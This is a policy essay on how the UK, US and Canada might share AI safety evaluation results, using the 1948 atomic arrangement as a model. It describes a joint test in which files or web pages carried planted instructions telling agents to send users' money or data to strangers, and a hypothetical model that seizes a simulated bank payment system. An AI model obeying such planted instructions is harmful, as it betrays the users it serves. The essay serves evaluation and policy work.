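The governments first said they would arrange staff exchanges, then said only that they would look into them. Their firm promises are also fairly vague. "Regular" could mean weekly or yearly, which matters when a test result can be out of date within a month. An exchange on "capabilities" could be a briefing on general trends or a full set of scores for an unreleased model, and the governments have not said which.

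The most important addition is the reference to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Intelligence agencies already have secure networks and cleared staff, and they customarily ask the source before passing a report on. The five countries' cybersecurity partnership had also already dealt with AI, calling on organisations in June 2026 to act on the fast-changing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

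These channels suit a report that a model has found a way into a widely used banking system, but they work less well for ordinary evaluation work because the people who need to compare prompts and scoring software may not have clearance. American officials may also read any report that Britain and Canada don't restrict to themselves. That would be welcome when the report warned of an attack, but awkward if it concerned an American model that the US government had not finished testing.

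Australia, like Canada, has such an arrangement. In May, it signed a memorandum with Britain on sharing information about new capabilities, risks and testing methods. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026) describes the Australian institute as still being set up. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, had said in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after its tests of Claude Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

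### What Canada can contribute

The British and American institutes exist partly to test models that companies submit voluntarily, as the Canadian business outlet The Logic noted when Canada founded its own institute. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which shares the initials CAISI with the American centre, has a different emphasis. It funds researchers through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and draws on the National Research Council, whose then president helped write the list of subjects in 1947. It also carries out projects for the government, including joint tests with other countries.

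Canada can therefore offer research skill more than early results. In July 2025 its institute agreed a $1 million partnership with AISI to fund work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* also mentions an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. This agreement might give Canada results that Britain lacks. The government is now spending $50 million to expand the institute, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*.

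Much useful evaluation work does not require access to the model. A Canadian team could read transcripts of a British test and notice that the model failed because of a faulty tool, or write new tasks for AISI to run. Canada has already done similar work for the network, translating test material, marking results and analysing transcripts. But Canada would need its own access from the developer to independently check a British result on an unreleased model, as Britain could check American results in 2024.

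### The network and its guidance

The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their own names. Britain took over as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the new name as a move towards rigorous, comparable testing.

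The change also made the network easier for the Trump administration to support. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement. One is that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test. The members could not agree on what evaluators should withhold. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists "What information should be shared, and what should not?" among the open questions.

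More detailed guidance followed in July, when the network met in Seoul. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is written for outside evaluators, and much of it concerns elicitation. Evaluators should try prompts on one set of questions and report scores only from a separate set they have not looked at, usually 20–30% of the total. They should record every change they made and why, whether the model's safeguards were on, and the exact version they tested. They should also keep full logs, because others cannot check the work from a summary score alone.

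Under the guidance on comparability, scoring should always be the same across models, but prompts can differ. A prompt that works badly with a model shows little about what that model can do, so evaluators may need a different prompt for each model to find the upper limit of its abilities. Two institutes could both follow this advice and still test the same model under different conditions.

The guidance leaves out most of what an exchange of dangerous-capability results would need. It does not cover interpreting results, building new tests, testing safeguards, or studying how much a model helps a human attacker. It refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention next. Members have so far agreed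 publicly on methods but have not promised to send one another their results.

### The joint test of AI agents

The network had by then run three joint tests, and the third showed how hard it is to grade an agent's work. Nine members took part in the third test. The United States did not, though the cyber testers used software that CAISI had published. The European Commission announced the EU's part in the work in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), when the network met in Vancouver in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

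Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave 156 tasks to two anonymous models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). They repeated the tasks in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and a model passed by refusing. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger, and the model passed by ignoring that instruction. The remaining tasks were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password.

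Model A passed an average of 46% of the tasks, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. Model B averaged 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. These pass rates measure more than safety, because a model could also fail a harmless task by refusing to help or, in some cases, by being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such tool failures. Model A's 54% failure rate is therefore not the rate at which it behaved dangerously. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points came to about three tasks.

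The pass rates came from human annotators. The testers also had two other models mark the same work, since automated judges are much cheaper. On average, one model's marks differed from the humans' on about 23% of tasks and the other's on about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The automated judges were usually more lenient than the humans. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask the user a question, the humans failed it for going along with part of the request, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, so a 23% disagreement rate changes the pass rate by less than 23 points. But most of the mistakes were lenient, so they mostly add up, and the average gap between the two models was only 23 points. An institute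 that relied on automated marking could therefore rate a model as safer than it would if it had people read the transcripts.

The human marks were imperfect too, because annotators could disagree about whether the same behaviour was harmful, and some were more willing than others to call a case impossible to assess.

AISI led the cyber part, in which British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on public hacking challenges. The results were more reassuring about comparability, because rewording the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text the models could process barely helped. But one model did worse when testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes output more random. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but AISI calls it Model F in its summary. Somebody probably swapped the labels, and a reader with only the summary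 could not have noticed.

### Whether one institute can use another's scores

The Singaporean and Korean institutes tested this question more directly in 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how both institutes gave three models the same 12 tasks, such as handling a refund or preparing a public report from internal records. Each institute ran every task ten times with each model. They used the same marking criteria and judge model, but each built its own testing software.

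On the six tasks Singapore designed, the best model completed 58.3% of runs both correctly and safely in Singapore's tests, but only 35.0% in Korea's. Nearly all of the gap came from correctness, since the model behaved safely in every Singaporean run and in 98.3% of the Korean ones. The two institutes would therefore have told a minister much the same thing about how carefully the model handled data, but different things about how capable it was, which would be the main question in a test for dangerous capabilities.

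Several differences could have contributed. Singapore used more imitation tools, while Korea connected some of its tests to live services. The institutes also simulated the user differently and set different limits on run length. With only six tasks, always succeeding at one task in Singapore and always failing it in Korea would shift a model's total by almost 17 points. The experiment cannot show which difference mattered most. The institutes had deliberately kept their set-ups separate to see whether the findings would change.

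Both institutes found that no model handled every task correctly and safely, and that the same model was the safest overall. An ally could reasonably act on findings that broad. But if two governments had agreed to warn their banks whenever a model passed 50% on a test, only one institute's score would have triggered the warning.

An institute can use another's scores if it also gets the prompts, software, marking rules and logs behind them. For public tests, this mostly requires good record-keeping, and the network's guidance should help. AISI and CAISI have co-written a paper on analysing logs, which the guidance recommends. Sharing these materials is harder for tests of dangerous capabilities, because elicitation methods are useful to attackers too.

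### Three channels, but not yet three tiers

The existing channels could easily become tiers. The network would exchange methods and the results of public tests. Britain and Canada would discuss capabilities and evaluation methods in more detail, and the most sensitive findings would go through the Five Eyes. These tiers would fit the current membership, since every Five Eyes country except New Zealand also belongs to the network.

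But a tier needs a rule about who may receive a given kind of information, when and on what conditions, and the governments have not published such a rule for any of the three channels. A British official with a successful jailbreak could not tell from the October announcement whether to send it to the Canadian institute, an intelligence agency or neither.

The closest thing to a written scheme for sharing evaluation results is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 blog post from the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It favors openness by default but distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result, but not information that would help someone misuse a model. Trusted bodies, including governments and evaluation networks, could get more sensitive information under suitable controls. Developers may need everything, including the details of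 each vulnerability. For test questions about weapons or cyberattacks, the post recommends that evaluators usually describe how they made and checked the questions, and share the questions themselves only with vetted recipients who need them.

This is sensible advice, but it treats all trusted governments alike. The post suggests that evaluators could send jailbreak methods securely to members of the network, which would mean up to ten governments, each with its own secrecy laws and relations with AI companies. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued more cautiously that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Case-by-case decisions would be slower, but they suit a jailbreak that still works.

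### When a result is not Britain's to pass on

The company contracts that may stop AISI from telling Washington what it has learned could also stop it from telling Canada. The October announcement does not mention contracts, but a promise of regular exchanges does not override them. A Five Eyes channel could keep a report secret, but AISI would still need the company's permission to send it.

American officials who disliked the October reversal would also have an argument for cutting Britain off again if AISI told Canada about a model that US agencies were still examining. Britain would presumably need US consent to share any finding that drew on classified American information. Canada's agreement with Cohere may similarly limit what it can tell Britain.

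In 1948 Britain dealt with a similar difficulty by asking its partners to approve a list of subjects before it shared anything with the Commonwealth. AISI could likewise ask companies, when it arranges a test, whether it may share the headline judgement, the scores and any urgent warning with named allies. A company would probably agree to some of this more readily before the test than after an embarrassing result.

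AISI can share its own tasks and testing software with Canada without any company's permission. The Canadian institute could run them once a model is public and discuss the result with anyone its agreements allowed. It would get that result later than Britain, and its score might well differ, so the two institutes would still need to compare their methods in detail.

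## Applying the 1948 rules to one set of AI evaluation results

Everyone involved has to agree on how to divide an evaluation result into parts before AISI can ask companies and Washington which parts it may pass on. In 1948 the three governments sorted atomic information by subject, recipient and level of detail. Researchers and companies have since proposed ways to sort sensitive AI information. A hypothetical case helps to show what the 1948 rules could add to those proposals.

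### How others have sorted sensitive results

Thurnherr designed her 2025 framework for the British and American institutes, which have better access to information than most institutes in the international network because frontier companies operate in their countries. She first asks whether sharing something would be useful, for example by helping institutes agree on a risk or avoid repeating each other's work. If so, she asks whether the information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks such as misuse. The answer to each of these two questions can be yes, no or unclear.

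If both answers are no, the information is a "No Brainer", such as evaluation standards or testing software, and the institutes should share it with the network by default. If either answer is yes, it is "High Trust" information, such as access to an unreleased model, and the institutes should keep it from the network for now. Everything else is a "Gray Area", and the institutes decide case by case.

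Results from testing an unreleased model are High Trust until the company releases the model, when they move to the Gray Area. A leak before release could give competitors valuable information, help a rival state catch up and damage the institute's relationship with the company. Once the model is released, anyone can try it, so there is less to protect.

Ending secrecy on the day a model is released makes sense for scores but less so for attack details. A transcript of a model breaking into a network becomes more dangerous that day, because other people can then use the same model to repeat the attack. It stays dangerous until somebody fixes the flaws the attack used. A result that contains both commercial and security secrets therefore needs a separate date for ending the secrecy of each.

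Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad and need splitting. For instance, she puts detailed evaluation methods in the Gray Area but warns that a leak could help malicious actors bring out a model's dangerous abilities, so the answer to her second test seems to be yes. She suggests that the institutes might share High Trust information one to one with trusted allies, but she doesn't set out rules for this. The 1948 arrangement may be useful here because it governed what three close partners told one another and kept from everyone else.

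Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. In their access–risk matrix, they rate each type of access, such as sending a model prompts or reading its weights, as low, medium or high risk for theft, jailbreaks and other dangers.

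They rate the risk from evaluation data and results as high for accidental exposure, medium for jailbreaks and low for weaponisation, meaning use of the model's abilities to do real harm. Permission to alter a model's internal workings is rated high for both jailbreaks and weaponisation. The weaponisation rating for evaluation results seems too low for a transcript that contains working attack code, but they put all evaluation results in one row and call their ratings indicative. They considered only private evaluators, not governments. Even so, the matrix suggests that an institute sending results to an ally should worry most about a careless mistake, such as saving a file in the wrong folder.

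AI companies have written down more of what they will share than governments have. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These three subjects are probably the closest modern equivalent of the nine areas in the 1948 modus vivendi.

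Unlike the 1948 drafters, the companies also limited what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including safety research, evaluations and improving safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot and have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments.

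Nobody seems to have compared AI sharing with the 1948 arrangement. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover physicists' early attempts at secrecy, the failed American plan for international control, the International Atomic Energy Agency and various arms treaties, but she does not discuss the modus vivendi. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer by proposing that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, but that resembles the joint programme of the 1949 talks more than the limited exchange of 1948.

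The comparison below is therefore original analysis, and no government has adopted the scheme it describes. Hatz argues that a nuclear precedent can be useful even where it fails, because the failure helps identify how AI differs.

### A hypothetical American finding

Suppose an American company gives CAISI an unreleased model. CAISI tests it on a practice copy of a bank's network, with defences running, and the model takes control of the payment system in four of ten attempts without human help. No released model has got more than halfway. During the tests, the model also finds a previously unknown flaw in software that banks in all three countries use. CAISI confirms the finding on day 1, and the company plans to release the model on day 42.

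Suppose also that the United States, Britain and Canada have an arrangement like the 1948 one, and that its list of subjects includes AI-assisted cyberattacks. The company has already agreed in its testing contract which layers of a result CAISI may share. Each row below is a tier with its own rule about who may receive the information, when and on what conditions.

| Layer of the result | Who receives it, and when | On whose authority | Onward limits | If Washington suspends the exchange |
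|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline judgement | AISI, the Canadian institute and both countries' cyber agencies, by day 2 | CAISI, with the company's advance permission | Officials and essential businesses that must prepare, without the company's name | Allies keep it and may act on it; urgent warnings continue |
| Scores | Named evaluators at both allied institutes, by day 7 | CAISI, with the company's advance permission | Nobody else before release | Updates stop; allies keep the scores, marked with the date and model version |
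| Test tasks | AISI, on day 10; Canada, once it has a suitable model to test | CAISI, and any agency whose secrets the tasks contain | No developers; other institutes only with CAISI's consent | AISI keeps its copy but may use it only for testing |
| Elicitation methods | Named AISI staff, on day 10 | CAISI for its own methods; the company for anything based on its confidential papers | Consent of whoever supplied the method | No new methods; AISI may still test with those it knows |
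| Transcripts | A few cleared AISI staff, from day 10, on an American computer system | CAISI and the company | No copies or onward disclosure | CAISI closes access the same day |
| Unrepaired flaw in bank software | The software's maker, on day 1; allied cyber agencies, by day 2 | The US cybersecurity agency | People who are repairing the software or protecting banks | Exempt, so warnings continue |
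| Access to the model | AISI, from day 10, on the company's computers | The company, with Washington's agreement | No copy of the weights | The company ends access; AISI can test the public version after release |

The Americans get a ten-day head start on the model, which lets them begin urgent repairs and leaves AISI about a month for its own tests. The ten days are only an illustration. If US agencies instead took the full thirty days allowed by Trump's June order, counted from day 1, AISI would have less than two weeks before release.

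Canada receives the warning as soon as Britain does because its banks run the same software. It does not have to pass a substantial-progress test first. It does not receive transcripts, which would be of little use to its institute without access to the model.

The table has no public tier before release, and there might be little public information afterwards. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, reported in June that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing body, evidently CAISI, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. If that remains the policy, allies may learn the American result only if they are told in confidence.

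Now suppose that on day 12 the White House asks the company to end British access and tells CAISI to stop the exchange. By then AISI has had only two days with the model, and the British cyber agency has already warned the banks. AISI keeps the judgement, scores and tasks, but it loses access to the transcripts and the model and can no longer get answers to its questions.

The loss would grow over the following weeks. If the company retrained the model on day 20, British officials would not know whether four successes in ten was still a fair estimate. AISI could run CAISI's tasks on the public version after day 42, but that version would have its safeguards switched on, so a failure might only mean that the model had refused. Revocable sharing lets Washington withhold further information, but Britain would still know about the original warning.

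Two duties should continue during the suspension. Britain should protect what it has already received, as the 2024 amendment to the nuclear agreement requires if that agreement ends, and each government should report serious flaws in software the others use. Washington could break this promise, as it could any informal promise, but it would have to do so knowingly rather than just leave a British question unanswered.

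### Testing the rules on this case

A list of subjects would settle from the start whether cyberattacks belonged in the exchange, but little else, as the Cyril Smith quarrel showed. The companies' agreement has a similar weakness, since information on a "capability of concern" could be one sentence or a working attack. The companies can accept that because each decides what to contribute. A government planning the defence of its banks needs to know what it will get, so a modern list should name the layer as well as the subject.

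Current usability, the rule that a recipient gets only what it can use at the time, works well for test tasks. Canada does not need them until it has a model to run them on, and every extra copy could leak. The rule is less suitable for warnings, and it could cause the same problem for AISI as it did for the Dominions. American officials could withhold the model and then refuse to share the elicitation methods because Britain could not use them without it. The governments could avoid this by agreeing that preparing a defence and checking a partner's conclusion both count as uses.

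The promise to share as far as national law allows would be harder to interpret now than in 1948, when British officials could read the 1946 Act. No comparable American law covers AI test results today, but confidential contracts restrict them, and the White House testing framework is secret. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information, reports that the administration reached an agreement in September 2026 with Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, but later declined to produce key documents about the framework. Unless British officials have seen more in private, they cannot tell whether an American refusal reflects a legal limit or a choice. Each partner should have to tell the others, at least in outline, which laws and contracts restrict it.

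Congress could also pass a law closer to the 1946 Act. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the Atomic Energy Act as a "ready precedent" for protecting sensitive AI research. If the new law, like the 1946 Act, made no exception for allies, CAISI might be unable to send even the scores. The reference to national law means that the United States would not be breaking a promise by withholding them.

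A small group of experts, one from each country, would suit this case. An evaluator knows that four successes in ten attempts is strong evidence that the attack is possible but weak evidence of its exact success rate, and can ask for the few transcripts that matter. But the 1948 version had no deadlines, and a correct answer on day 43 would be too late to affect the release. The experts should have perhaps two working days to reply before the question goes to a named senior official.

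The company would need to take part whenever the group discussed the model or the company's confidential papers. It should not have a say over the flaw in the banks' software, which is somebody else's product. The coordinators should see a list of what each country holds but not the transcripts, because Donald Maclean's position in the 1948 secretariat gave him access to secrets from every part of the arrangement.

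If Britain wanted to warn Australia, whose banks might use the same program, the 1948 rule on prior consultation would require it to consult its partners but let it go ahead even if they objected. That seems right for an anonymous warning, provided the partners have a day or so to reply. Sharing an elicitation method over their objections would be reckless, so that should require their consent.

The 1948 duty also covered a country's own secrets. Today it would oblige AISI to consult Washington before telling Canada about a British test of a French model. The 1958 rule fits better because it covered only information from the other partner. Governments should also avoid promising results they may not be free to share. In January 2024 Michelle Donelan told The Logic that Britain would share information about tests and their results with Canada. Britain had not yet signed its testing agreement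 with the United States or settled which American or company information it could pass on.

The 1948 review triggers mostly concerned ore, and a quarterly check like the one on uranium stocks could miss all 42 days of the hypothetical case. Better triggers would be a new version of the model, a change to the release date, a leak, or a real attack using the flaw. Any partner should also be able to call a review if its questions go unanswered past the deadline, a right Britain did not clearly have in 1948.

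Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, would start the exchange earlier. They divide a dangerous capability into the smaller abilities a model needs first, and recommend that companies tell the safety institutes about each one as soon as internal tests reveal it. The institutes would then tell one another. In the bank case, allies might have heard when an early version of the model first got past the outer defences, months before day 1. They would have had more time to prepare, but would also have received warnings about other models that never became dangerous. A sensible compromise would be to agree on two or three stages serious enough to report.

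### Whether the recipient can keep a secret

CAISI would need to know that AISI could protect the result before sending more than the headline finding. Pistillo and Stix suggest that security should increase with how dangerous the capability is, up to formal classification, and that institutes should exchange information only if the recipient can protect it. In late 2024 they thought AISI most likely handled companies' information as "official-sensitive-commercial", which is within the lowest of Britain's three classification levels. A transcript containing a working attack would probably need a higher level.

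The partners should write down the actual precautions for each layer rather than rely on matching labels, since the United States, for example, has a "confidential" level below "secret" and Britain does not. Britain similarly asked for common security standards before sharing reactor information with the Dominions. Hurel and colleagues suggest several precautions that would suit transcripts, including a log of each session, accounts that expire automatically and an agreed process for reporting breaches. Automatic expiry is particularly useful because nobody has to remember to close an account after a project ends.

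The AI Security Institute reported on 1 October 2026 that it had recently tightened security around its frontier AI evaluations and still had work to do. An American official could reasonably ask to see the improvements. But if the supplier alone judges the recipient's security, it can always find a reason to delay sharing. Regular inspections of each side by the other would give the partners a fairer basis for deciding whether to share. They would cover CAISI too, since it would be holding British tests.

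### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that the model belongs to a company, and governments cannot promise each other information they do not own. The company in the hypothetical case might refuse permission to share half the table. Or it might agree, but submit its next model late or not at all because it disliked how CAISI handled the result. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares too widely, and that the institute may not know enough to ask for what is missing.

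But companies do share sensitive information when they trust the terms. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have sent jailbreaks to direct competitors, and a government institute does not sell a competing product. CAISI could also start by asking to share only the headline judgement, which reveals little about how the company built its model, and the software flaw, which has almost nothing to do with the company's trade secrets. If a company refused even that, CAISI could decline to describe the testing as cooperation with allies, but it could not force the company to agree without a new law.

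Another objection is that no one can take back knowledge once it is shared. Hurel and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved researchers in 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, and no agreement could have got it back. For this reason, in the hypothetical case, AISI would never hold the weights and would read transcripts only on an American system.

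Scores are less of a worry because they go out of date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute covers models released up to October 2025, so it could not help a reader judge Claude Mythos Preview the following April. If Britain kept a two-month-old score after a suspension, the United States would lose little. Test tasks and elicitation methods need stricter conditions because they stay useful for longer, since testers can try them on the next model.

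The speed of change also makes a suspension more damaging. Atomic information was still useful to Britain after a wait of more than two years. In the bank case, a one-month suspension would cover nearly all the time AISI had for testing before release. The partners could agree that every suspension lapses after, say, two weeks unless a senior official renews it and tells the other governments why. The 1948 arrangement had no such rule, and an American administration might not want to accept the limit, but a government with a serious reason to stop sharing should be able to state it every two weeks.

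The objection that safety findings and capability findings overlap is harder to answer. Thurnherr points out that research that makes AI safer also tends to make it more reliable, and therefore more useful. The software that brings out a model's hacking ability might also improve a commercial programming assistant. The drafters of the 1948 agreement faced much the same problem with power reactors and never solved it.

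Restricting use, as the companies have done, would probably work better than trying to separate the findings. AISI could promise to use American methods only for testing and defence, and not to give them to British AI companies. It could also record which staff had seen them. These steps would discourage deliberate misuse, but nobody could prove that an evaluator's memory of a method had not influenced a product years later. For the few methods with the greatest commercial value, CAISI could run a test at AISI's request and send back only the result. This should be an exception, because AISI would have to trust CAISI's work.

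Finally, Britain no longer has anything comparable to its 1948 uranium to offer, but it is skilled at testing AI models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and has built demanding tests of its own. It has also argued that state evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into their tests. British knowledge of foreign hackers could therefore improve an American evaluation.

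Britain's skill in testing models gives it less leverage than uranium ore did, because an American company can release a model without a British test or have it tested by private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. In September 2026 the White House was prepared to go without early British testing. It reversed that position largely without explanation, so the reversal is not good evidence that the United States depends on AISI.

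On the other hand, Britain does not use up its skill by sharing it, and AISI can show its value with each new model. In the bank case, AISI could repeat the American test with its own tasks between day 10 and day 42. If the model then succeeded in nine attempts out of ten instead of four, the Americans would learn before release that they had badly underestimated the model, and they would have a practical reason to include Britain in the next test.
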